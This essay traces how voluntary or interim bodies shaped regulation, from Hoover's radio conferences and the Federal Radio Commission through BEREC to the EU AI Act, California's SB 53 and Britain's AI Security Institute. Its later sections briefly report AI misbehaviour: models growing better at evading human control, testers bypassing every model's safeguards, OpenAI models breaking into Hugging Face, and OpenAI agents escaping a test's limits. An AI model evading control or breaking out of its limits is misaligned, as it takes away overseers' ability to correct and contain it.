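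When Herbert Hoover became Secretary of Commerce in 1921, the country had fewer than 50,000 full-sized receiving sets. A year later his department put the number at more than 600,000. In 1923 an appeals court ruled that he had to license anyone who met the Act's requirements, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts*. He could look for a wavelength that would cause less interference, but he couldn't refuse a license because the airwaves were crowded.

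### Four conferences and an umpire

Hoover called conferences of officials, engineers, broadcasters, manufacturers and amateurs every year from 1922 to 1925. He later recalled in *Radio Gets A Policeman* that the participants agreed to accept him as umpire between meetings, regardless of what the law allowed.

The first conference divided the wavelengths among services such as shipping, aircraft, amateurs and broadcasting. It also asked Congress to give the Secretary real authority over stations, according to the Radio Service Bulletin's *Report of Department of Commerce Conference on Radio Telephony* (1922). Conference members wanted to ban direct advertising and to stop issuing broadcasting licences in any region where all the wavelengths were taken. Where services conflicted, government stations would have priority, followed by public institutions such as universities, then private stations,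 and finally stations that sold airtime.

The second conference, in March 1923, spread broadcasters over a much wider band, but the department did not force any station to leave the crowded 360-metre wavelength, and eighty-six were still there in October 1924. According to the Radio Service Bulletin's *Recommendations of the National Radio Committee* (1923), the conference also declared that the 1912 Act already let the department withhold licences to prevent interference, and offered to help defend this view in court. That view was optimistic, since the appeals court had ruled against Hoover the month before.

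Hoover called the conferences an "experiment in industrial self-government" when he opened the third one, according to the Department of Commerce's *Recommendations for Regulation of Radio* (1924). He admitted his powers were inadequate, but he doubted any law could keep up with the technology. He thought a 1912 international agreement that put most ships on two or three wavelengths had become a "straight-jacket".

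By the fourth conference, in November 1925, the arrangement had little room for new stations. The Department of Commerce's *Proceedings of the Fourth National Radio Conference* (1926) reports 578 stations on 89 wavelengths, about 6.5 for each, and more than 175 applicants waiting. The combined power of stations of at least 500 watts had more than tripled in a year, from 67,500 to 236,500 watts, and stronger stations had to be further apart to share a wavelength. The conference recommended a federal law and asked Hoover to issue no more broadcasting licences until Congress passed it.

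### The station that broke the agreement

Zenith, a radio manufacturer near Chicago, had a licence to broadcast for two hours on Thursday nights, and only when a General Electric station in Denver didn't want the time. On 19 December 1925 Zenith broadcast outside those hours and on a different wavelength. The government prosecuted the company and its president, E. F. McDonald, who had sat on the fourth conference's legislation committee five weeks earlier.

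The government lost *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* in April 1926. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois held that Congress had written the operating rules into the 1912 Act and had withheld from the Secretary "the power to prescribe additional regulations". The judge also found no standard in the Act for Hoover to use in dividing time between Zenith and General Electric.

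The Attorney General then advised that the Secretary could not assign channels, set operating hours, or limit a station's power or the length of its licence. A later court opinion, *United States v. American* (vLex), describes a "scramble for preferred channels" in which new stations went on the air and owners claimed wavelengths as property. In December 1926 Congress limited broadcasting licences to 90 days and made applicants give up any such claim. It passed the Radio Act on 23 February 1927, ten months after the Zenith ruling.

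Hoover believed that the voluntary system had delayed the law. Members of congressional committees kept telling him, "It's working all right; why do you bother us?" This is unusually direct evidence of displacement, because the official who ran the scheme reported that legislators gave it as their reason for waiting. But Hoover was writing decades later, and his account makes the scheme look good. He also wrote that he had wanted more experience before anyone drafted a law, and that Congress was busy and expected pressure from competing interests.

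The speed of events in 1926 supports him. Congress waited almost five years after the first conference asked for a law, but acted within a year of losing the voluntary system. If broadcasters had ignored Hoover in 1923, Congress might well have legislated two or three years earlier. An earlier law could have been worse, though. In 1924 many people feared that stations of more than 1,000 watts would drown out their neighbours, and a statute passed that year might have written the 1,000-watt limit into law. A year's experience with stronger stations later suggested that they mostly improved reception.

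### What Congress took from the conferences

| Subject | Conference recommendation | Radio Act 1927 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of wavelengths | Public control (Hoover's position throughout) | Licence holders may use channels but not own them |
| Test for a licence | Benefit to the public (1925) | "Public interest, convenience, or necessity" |
| Licensing authority | Secretary of Commerce (1925) | Commission for one year, then mainly the Secretary |
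| Longest licence | Five years (1925) | Three years |
| Direct advertising | Complete ban (1922) | No power for the commission to make rules on it |

On licensing, the Act was stricter than the voluntary system and in one respect stricter than the industry had asked for. The broadcasters' association had proposed a test of "convenience and necessity", but it also wanted "due consideration" for existing stations. Hoover had warned the same conference against freezing current users in "their favored positions". Congress sided with Hoover on paper by giving stations no right to their channels once their licences ran out.

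The ban on advertising disappeared. By 1925 broadcasters had argued that public opinion was enough to control advertising, and the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Radio Act of 1927* notes that the Act gave the commission no authority over it. The first conference's preference for universities over commercial stations didn't become a rule either. Broadcasters had good reason to support a law against interference, because interference kept listeners from hearing them, but much less reason to support limits on how they made money.

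### A commission with one year to finish

Some members of Congress wanted an independent commission to license stations, while others preferred the Secretary of Commerce. As a compromise, the Act gave most licensing to the Secretary, but only after a commission had done it for a year from its first meeting. The commission had five members, one from each of five geographical zones. After that year it would handle disputes and appeals, and its members' pay would fall from $10,000 a year to $30 for each day they worked. The Act therefore put a sunset clause on the commission's main power but not on the commission itself.

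The commissioners first met on 15 March 1927. Congress renewed their licensing power until March 1929, then until the end of that year, and in December 1929 until further notice. The congestion had taken more than a year to sort out, and the commissioners also had an interest in continuing. In 1929 most of them told a House committee that too many problems remained unsolved for them to stop, according to the trade magazine Radio Broadcast (1929). The only one who objected had already left. Most broadcasters didn't mind which body regulated them, so industry pressure doesn't seem to explain the renewals.

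The commission's short life weakened it. Caldwell (1930), in *Three Years of Federal Radio Commission*, counted ten people in five seats over three years. Congress gave the commission no appropriation in its first year and twice cut the commissioners' terms to one year. Each renewal brought hostile questioning from congressional committees, and members of Congress constantly pressed for favours in particular cases. Caldwell had been the commission's general counsel and was partly defending its record, but the statutes confirm the short terms.

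Renewal also let Congress change the commission's instructions. The U.S. Congress' *An Act Continuing for one year the powers and authority* (1928) required the commission to divide licences, wavelengths, airtime and power as equally as possible among the zones, and to divide each zone's share among its states by population. The law was meant to help regions with few strong stations, such as the South. Caldwell called it unscientific. The zones differed greatly in area, and fewer stations could share a wavelength in the Northeast than in the whole of the West.

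### Who gained from the 1928 reallocation

The commission's response to the new rule took effect on 11 November 1928. It set aside 40 "cleared" channels, eight in each zone, mainly so that a single powerful station could use each one at night without interference and reach distant rural listeners. Most other stations had to share regional or local channels and use less power.

Large commercial stations gained the most, especially those owned by or carrying programmes from the national networks. They could afford the transmitters. A good station already cost more than $150,000 to build in 1925, and often $100,000 a year to run. Many university stations ended up with poor hours or shared channels, and a number closed. The commission had also written a rule limiting the duplication of network programmes on cleared channels, but it postponed the rule about five weeks before the reallocation,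 according to the Department of Commerce's *Radio Service Bulletin* (1928).

Large companies did not always get what they wanted. The commission refused to renew General Electric's licence to run its station in Schenectady, New York, at all hours, and the company had to appeal, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *General Electric Co. v. Federal Radio Commission* (1929) records. But the general pattern was clear by the end of 1938, when 341 of the country's 660 commercial stations were affiliated with a national network and those stations used 97% of all night-time broadcasting power. The reallocation can't account for all of that share, because networks also had better programmes and more advertisers, but it did decide which stations could broadcast across several states at night.

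### From the temporary commission to the FCC

In 1934 Congress replaced the Federal Radio Commission with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which also regulated telephones and telegraphs. The Communications Act of that year repealed the 1927 Act but kept its public interest test, most of its licensing system and, with minor changes, the rules on appeals that Congress had revised in 1930. The earlier commission's orders and licences stayed in force until someone changed them, under a provision that survives in the U.S. Code's *Effect of transfer* (2021). Most of the staff moved to the FCC, and Eugene Sykes, the last of the original radio commissioners, became its first chairman.

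Senators Robert Wagner and Henry Hatfield proposed cancelling every existing licence and reserving a quarter of the channels for educational, religious and other non-profit stations, but the Senate voted this down. By then, station owners had been investing on the basis of the 1928 assignments for nearly six years, and cancelling those assignments would have disrupted listeners' service as well as their business.

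Parts of the pattern lasted for decades. Congress repealed the equal shares for zones in 1936, even though they were set by statute. The division into clear, regional and local channels, which the commission had created by order, survived much longer. In 1980 the FCC limited the protection of clear-channel stations to roughly 750 miles, so that new stations could use the same frequencies further away. Nobody had as much interest in defending the zones as the clear-channel stations had in defending their protection. *Big Voices of the Air* (Foust, 2000) describes how these stations had lobbied farm groups, rural listeners, Congress and the FCC.

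Equipment also made the system hard to change. The 1925 conference had refused to widen the broadcasting band, partly because millions of receivers would have become at least partly obsolete. FM radio needed new receivers anyway, and in 1940 the FCC planned to drop the old classes on FM and give all stations in a market the same coverage, according to Broadcasting (1940), another trade magazine. So the regulator kept its first design only where stations and listeners had already paid for it. This fits Pierson's account of set-up costs better than the idea that officials stop thinking about old rules.

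Much of this would probably have happened even if the commission had been permanent from the start. Any regulator that divided up the wavelengths in 1928 would have created owners who wanted to keep their share. The one-year term had the narrower effect of giving Congress repeated chances to intervene, and Congress used the first to impose the equal-shares rule. Short licences didn't prevent lock-in either. Broadcasters had to renew them every three months until the 1930s, yet the main assignments outlasted the commission that made them.

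### Europe's regulators form a network

European telecoms had binding rules, but national authorities held most of the power to apply them. As governments opened their telephone monopolies to competition in the 1990s, each country needed a regulator to decide, for example, what a former monopoly could charge competitors for using its lines. In 1997 these regulators formed the Independent Regulators Group, an informal body with no power over its members, to compare methods.

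In 2002 the European Commission, the EU's executive, created the European Regulators Group to advise it. The group's members were the heads of the national regulators. They were supposed to apply EU law consistently, but a regulator could ignore the group's common position if it disagreed. Like the data protection working party that preceded the European Data Protection Board, the group was an interim institution only at the European level.

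EU directives in 2002 had also given the Commission a veto over some of national regulators' decisions. It could reject a regulator's definition of a market or its finding that a company dominated that market, but not the remedy, such as a price limit or a duty to share cables, which affected companies most directly.

The Commission proposed a European Electronic Communications Market Authority in November 2007. The authority would have had its own staff and budget, replaced the advisory group and taken over the EU's network security agency. The Commission would also have gained a veto over remedies, with the authority advising it. Much of the new binding power would have gone to the Commission, so the plan looked like an attempt to transfer control to Brussels as well as to strengthen the regulator.

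The national regulators opposed the plan and offered to strengthen their existing group instead. National governments and the European Parliament also rejected the Commission's design. In November 2009 they compromised on the Body of European Regulators for Electronic Communications (BEREC). The heads of the national regulators make up its board and normally decide by a two-thirds majority. A small office in Riga supports them and, unlike BEREC itself, is an EU body with its own legal personality.

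BEREC had more influence than the group it replaced. National regulators and the Commission had to take "utmost account" of its opinions, and the Commission had to consult it before objecting to a remedy. But BEREC could not fine a company or overrule a regulator. The Commission's objection to a remedy was only a recommendation, and a national regulator could go ahead with the remedy if it explained why.

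### Why the network stayed a network

In *Institutional Path-Dependencies in Europe's Networked Modes of Governance*, Boeger and Corkin (2017) argue that such networks survive because early choices reinforce themselves. A network gives national regulators contacts, shared expertise and a voice in European policy, so they have something to lose if a central agency takes over. Governments that want technical advice on a proposal for such an agency will also naturally ask these regulators for it. The telecoms regulators were in this position by 2007. They had worked together for ten years and could offer legislators a functioning alternative to the Commission's plan.

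Levi-Faur (2011) argues in *Regulatory Networks and Regulatory Agencification* that EU agencies often grow out of networks and keep much of the network inside them, because national regulators sit on their boards and do much of the work. This is a reason not to treat networks and agencies as opposites, and a change of legal form may therefore shift less power than it seems to. BEREC is an especially cautious example, a network with an agency attached as its secretariat.

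However, national governments, which had to approve the law, may have blocked the stronger authority for their own reasons. Many did not want to give the Commission more control over an important industry. Proposals for a European telecoms regulator had already failed for lack of support in the 1990s, before the advisory group existed. EU case law also made it difficult to give an agency broad discretion. If the regulators had never formed a group, governments would probably still have refused the authority, and Europe might have ended up with less coordination.

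Energy and finance offer a rough comparison. In the early 2000s the Commission created advisory groups of national regulators in both fields. In 2009 the EU agreed to replace the energy group with an agency that could make binding decisions on some cross-border questions. In January 2011 three financial authorities replaced advisory committees, after the financial crisis had exposed the weakness of national supervision. So regulators who belonged to a network sometimes did end up in an agency, and governments sometimes accepted one. Telecoms had no comparable crisis, and local telephone lines mostly don't create the shared problems that cross-border electricity grids do.

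The governments' resistance explains the 2009 outcome better than the network's influence does, though that influence probably grew afterwards. In 2016 the Commission proposed to turn BEREC into a full agency with some binding powers, and BEREC's members again argued for keeping its existing form. The 2018 regulation left BEREC without legal personality. A related law let the Commission veto certain remedies, but only if BEREC agreed with its objection, so the national regulators gained a share in a binding power while keeping their network.

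## AI laws that grew out of advisory groups

Europe's telecoms regulators already had laws to enforce when they formed an advisory group, but on AI the EU began with advice. The European Commission appointed its High-Level Expert Group in June 2018, and the AI Act entered into force six years later. California's sequence was more unusual, because the governor vetoed a bill and then asked a panel of experts what a better one should contain. The AI Act and California's eventual law both borrowed a good deal from the experts, but it is harder to tell whether the experts made either law arrive sooner.

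### The expert group's red lines

The Commission's group had 52 members, and its first job was to write ethics guidelines. Two members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online shop Zalando, had to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that their list included citizen scoring, automatic identification by face, disguised AI systems and research on autonomous weapons.

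By December 2018 the group's draft called such uses "critical concerns", and the copy on a European Commission website notes that members disagreed about how serious they were. The final guidelines of April 2019 contained neither the phrase "red lines" nor the word "non-negotiable". Metzinger blamed the industry members, who held 26 of the 52 seats, counting trade associations. Only four members were experts in ethics. But some of the pressure for cuts came from academics. A passage on long-term risks, such as AI that improves itself without supervision, shrank to a footnote after Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group over it.

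Metzinger nevertheless considered the guidelines the best in the world on the subject, according to extracts from his article in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. He objected to their purpose. He accused companies of "ethics washing", which he described in a speech reported by Times Higher Education as cultivating ethical debates to delay or avoid regulation. He thought governments sometimes did it too.

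He had some evidence. The group was also supposed to advise on legislation, but it stopped those discussions in November 2018 because the voluntary guidelines were running late. Klöver and Fanta add that the head of Digitaleurope, a technology lobby group that saw little need for stricter laws, shared responsibility for drafting the legal advice.

But within three months of publishing its guidelines, the group was asking for some of the rules that Metzinger feared it would prevent. Its recommendations, published on 26 June 2019, included a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals and a call to define red lines (ALLAI, *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*). The group also wanted policymakers to consider a compulsory assessment for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives (Inside Privacy, 2019). The digital rights organisation Access Now welcomed the proposed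 ban but thought the recommendations were too concerned with spreading AI quickly. A comment in Wired-Gov's *AI HLEG publishes recommendations for Trustworthy AI* objected that new regulation would undercut guidelines meant to be voluntary.

### From seven requirements to a law

Demand for a law predated the group. Stix points out that the European Parliament had called for a European AI agency in 2017. In April 2019, Metzinger predicted that only the next Commission could realistically set red lines. That July, Ursula von der Leyen, who was about to become president of the Commission, promised AI legislation within 100 days of taking office.

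The new Commission started with a discussion paper in February 2020. Two ethicists from the group complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. But the AI Act it proposed in April 2021 did contain prohibitions. The proposal would have banned social scoring by public authorities, with fines of up to 6% of global revenue or €30 million, according to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Parliament and the national governments extended the ban to companies and raised the maximum fine to 7% or €35 million.

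The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) set out seven requirements for such systems. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) calls the guidelines the backbone of the EU AI Act's approach to trustworthiness. Most of the requirements became duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Others appear mainly in the Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain an EU law but are not legally binding.

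| Requirement in the guidelines | In the AI Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Duty for high-risk systems | Starts December 2027 |
| Technical robustness and safety | Duty for high-risk systems | Starts December 2027 |
| Privacy and data governance | Data-quality duty for high-risk systems; the GDPR covers privacy | Starts December 2027; the GDPR already applies |
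| Transparency | Instructions for high-risk systems; notices and labels for chatbots and deepfakes | Notices and labels apply; the rest starts December 2027 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Bias checks for high-risk systems; inclusive design is mostly voluntary | Bias checks start December 2027 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly recitals and voluntary codes | Mostly voluntary |
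| Accountability | Records, documentation and conformity assessment for high-risk systems | Starts December 2027 |
| None (the group removed its red lines) | Prohibited practices | Nine prohibitions apply |

The high-risk duties start in August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices.

The prohibitions and the rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, both went well beyond the guidelines. The 2021 proposal had no specific duties for such models. Legislators added most of them after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Companies with the most advanced models now have to address several large-scale risks, including loss of control, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a copy of a Commission press release. Binding law now covers a risk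 close to the one that the expert group had moved to a footnote, and the group deserves little credit for that.

The Act is narrower in other ways. The guidelines were for AI in general, while most of the matching duties in the Act cover only high-risk systems. The Act also excludes military uses, so it doesn't cover autonomous weapons, which the 2018 draft had listed as a concern.

Ferrario notes that one of the Act's recitals includes a request to take the guidelines into account. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, used language models to link the Act's individual obligations to the guidelines' seven requirements and found 537 links. Five experts reviewed 37 software requirements that the tool had written from those obligations, and they mostly agreed with the links. But the seven requirements are so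 broad that almost any sensible rule about AI would match one of them, so the links are weaker evidence of influence than the recital.

### What applies and what has to wait

Three groups of duties apply in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*:

- Eight prohibitions have applied since February 2025, including those on social scoring and on harmful manipulation. A ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, started on 2 December 2026.
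- Providers of general-purpose models have had to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data since August 2025. Models that were already on the market then have until August 2027, as Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline* explains.
- Since August 2026, chatbots have had to identify themselves and users of deepfakes have had to label them. AI-generated content also needs a machine-readable mark, though systems already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to add it.

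The high-risk duties, which contain most of what the expert group wanted, were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. For AI inside regulated products, the start date moved from August 2027 to August 2028, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

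The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the statute's delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up authorities and assessment systems. Leaving technical detail to standards can keep a statute short, but here the statute had to wait for them. The regulation also permanently weakened companies' duty to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Companies now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

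The delay may also exempt more products, because high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. Companies therefore have an extra sixteen months to sell systems under that exception. Britain's licences of right gave drug companies a similar reason to hurry.

By the strictest count, the AI Act took a little over eight years, from the group's appointment in June 2018 to August 2026, when the Commission could first penalise a company for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. For high-risk systems, the wait will be nine and a half years. The law is much stricter than the voluntary guidelines, and the seven requirements carried over well, though the staff did not because the group's mandate ended in 2020. I think the group had almost no effect on timing. It interrupted its own legal work for a few months, but the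 Parliament and the new Commission both wanted a law anyway.

### A voluntary code inside a binding law

The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, but it doesn't explain in detail how. Formal European standards will eventually provide that detail. Until then, companies can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission and published in July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, and its chapter on safety and security is for providers of the most advanced models.

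Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are binding. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply, while those that refuse have to show it some other way. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, but both still have to obey the Act. By contrast, a developer that declines a test by AISI has no legal duty to test anything.

This arrangement removes the usual form of displacement, because companies can't use a code to prevent a law that already exists. But they can still bargain over what the law means in practice. The people who write the formal standards will probably start from the code, so a weak clause in it could last a long time.

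Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

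Its capacity is more modest. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). National authorities are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point was, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The article also quotes Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

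### California's veto and second attempt

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024 without waiting for an expert group. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

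When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that three experts would help the state design better rules. They were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill; Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. Their working group's final report, published in June 2025, recommended more disclosure by developers, independent checks on their claims, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. The group cited the early internet in warning that early choices about a technology can be hard to reverse, which is also Pierson's argument about lock-in.

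Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, already had a smaller bill, SB 53, on whistleblowers and public computing. In July 2025 he added disclosure and incident-reporting duties that he said followed the group's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Duty to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm; no release if the risk was unreasonable | No general duty of care; large developers must follow their own published safety framework |
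| Testing | Compulsory risk assessment before release, and yearly outside audits from 2026 | Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments; no compulsory audit |
| Disclosure | Published safety protocol; incident reports within 72 hours | Published framework and a report on each new model; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, or 30% for a repeat, if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, even if nobody was harmed |

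Suppose a company spent $200 million on computing to train a model. Under SB 1047, a violation that caused serious harm could have cost it $20 million, and a repeat violation $60 million. Under SB 53, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. SB 53's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so for any of them that penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

California had a law in force about fifteen months after it announced its working group, the fastest of the cases here. But the legislature had already passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, when the group began. Most of that bill would have applied from January 2025, although its largest penalties covered only violations from 2026 on. The year's delay therefore weakened regulation more than it postponed it.

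Newsom might have vetoed SB 1047 even without an expert group to appoint, since the technology industry had lobbied hard against the bill and he objected to its design. But the group made the veto easier to defend, and a year later it gave him a reason to sign SB 53. The group's text carried over quickly into that law, with the large exception of its recommendation for independent verification. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement. California's weaker choice did not stop Illinois from later passing an audit law, though federal pre-emption could still override both states' laws.

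### How the Seoul promises became duties

SB 53 relies on documents that companies first promised voluntarily. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit in February 2025. Four more joined later. Each framework was supposed to explain how the company would assess severe risks and at what point a risk would become intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that point. About a dozen had published a framework by early 2025.

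In California a large developer now has to write such a framework, publish it, review it every year and follow it. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if it doesn't. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code also agree to write a framework and give it to the AI Office.

California's SB 53 adopted the form of the Seoul promise but left out its most demanding part. Companies must describe their risk thresholds and safeguards, but the law doesn't say how low a threshold must be or require a company to stop when it reaches one. If one developer's framework says it will halt training when a model can help someone build a biological weapon, and another's says it will consider further safeguards, only the first developer would break the law by continuing to train. This gives careful companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, and any company can weaken its framework as long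 as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

This is close to what critics of interim bodies would predict. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other leading developers already followed. Canada's Parliament knew which "should" clauses it was copying into its privacy law, whereas California's legislators made companies' documents binding before the companies had finished writing them. But a company can no longer sign a pledge and then publish nothing. The law requires more than the Seoul signatories that missed their deadline, and the large developers that never signed, had been doing.

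### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, which had produced the 1981 data protection treaty, set up an ad hoc committee on AI in 2019. Stix described it in 2021 as examining what an international legal framework could look like. At the end of 2021, the committee recommended a binding treaty that would cover risks from both public bodies and private companies. A new committee negotiated the text, with the United States, Canada and Japan taking part. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024.

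Going from an advisory committee to a treaty in five years is fast, but the treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council members. It is also the weakest of these texts. Governments must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI, but they can choose whether to apply the treaty's rules to private companies or take other measures of their own. The treaty creates no authority that can issue fines. The negotiators kept the ad hoc committee's idea of a binding treaty but made it optional to treat companies the same as public authorities.

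The AI treaty also puts less pressure on governments than the 1981 treaty, which helped push Britain into passing a data protection law. Britain signed the AI treaty the day it opened for signature, but Parliament has still not passed an AI law.

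## AI bodies that still have no binding law behind them

Britain has had a government team studying advanced AI since April 2023, and the United States announced its own institute that November. By early December 2026, neither country had a national law requiring developers to submit their models for testing. The wait isn't unusual, since Britain's voluntary drug committee had been working for almost five years before Parliament passed the Medicines Act. But both governments have passed up chances to legislate, and their stated reasons help to show whether the testing bodies influenced those decisions.

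### Britain's promised statute

The British taskforce became the AI Safety Institute around the time of an international summit in November 2023, where leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that the institute could not get access to some developers' models, according to Rowe in *MPs on AI*. The committee asked the next government to identify any company that had refused. Publicity was about the strongest penalty available, because the agreement these companies had broken was not legally binding.

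After Labour won the 2024 election, the government began drafting a bill to make AI companies' voluntary promises legally binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into an arm's-length body, according to media reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. Ministers fund such bodies but do not run them from day to day. The plan would have moved both the promises and the testing body into law, as supporters of interim institutions hope. But in August 2025 the government was still preparing to consult on a bill, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025).

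By then the institute had replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security". A minister told Parliament in February 2025 that the new name reflected what the team had "always focused on" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The institute would study how criminals and hostile states might use AI for weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, while other officials dealt with bias and discrimination. A regulator that grew out of AISI would therefore know a lot about biological weapons but rather little about software that unfairly rejects job applicants.

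By December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). The models were improving quickly at attacking and defending computer systems, and they far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of chemistry and biology. Testers could still bypass every model's safeguards, though doing so took 40 times as long as it once had. Models were also getting better at evading human control. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* welcomed the results as hard numbers for a discussion that had often relied on speculation.

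A year later, the report hasn't visibly brought a law closer, though it should have if a lack of evidence were the main thing holding legislators back. Ministers could also use its findings to argue either for waiting, by citing the stronger safeguards, or for a law, by citing the growing capabilities.

### What AISI cannot compel

*Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, calls AISI's work "invaluable" but points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. AISI has already faced two of these problems. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, and had earlier launched Mythos and Fable after AISI found ways round their safeguards.

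The MPs listed ten gaps in British law, including the missing powers over access, incidents and release, and the lack of any official definition of acceptable risk. AISI can measure how much a model helps someone trying to make a poison, but somebody else has to decide how much help is too much. The Ada Lovelace Institute had raised this in 2025, when it asked who would decide what "safe AI" meant under the promised bill.

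In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when they caused harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Its researchers thought AISI had world-class technical skills but that its work was disconnected from regulatory action. On this argument, more testing would achieve little unless an authority had to act on the results. Stix reached the same conclusion about analytical bodies in general.

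The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, wanted something broader. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, called for an AI bill and a new regulator, with bans on the most dangerous uses and strong penalties. Many of its examples had little to do with the most advanced models. They included sexualised deepfakes, software that profiles prisoners, and facial recognition in public without consent. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, wanted a single regulator with "the teeth to ensure enforcement", according to the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

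These proposals would need different laws. A short act could give AISI the power to demand and test models, which would deliver part of what the Ada Lovelace Institute wants but almost none of what the human rights committee wants. A general AI bill would take far longer to write and would have more opponents. Campaigners who agree that Britain needs a law may therefore struggle to agree on what it should contain.

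Because AISI has no statutory basis, it is also exposed to changes in government. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in 2026, abolished the technology department that had run AISI. In September ministers admitted that parts of the old department had still not been reassigned (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). That month the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director that AISI had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months, then proposed a date when MPs would be away. A statute could require AISI to report to Parliament at fixed times, even if it gave AISI no power over companies.

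### Incidents and the cyber security bill

The government did respond to accidents. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test. The chair of another Commons committee wrote to AI minister Kanishka Narayan about it in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asking whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that the government "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks of their own technology. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), the minister promised a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, and said ministers would also consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services.

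A week later the government proposed an amendment to that bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a fairly limited measure that would help the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with further regulations to follow after consultation. In a comment article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads the same clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

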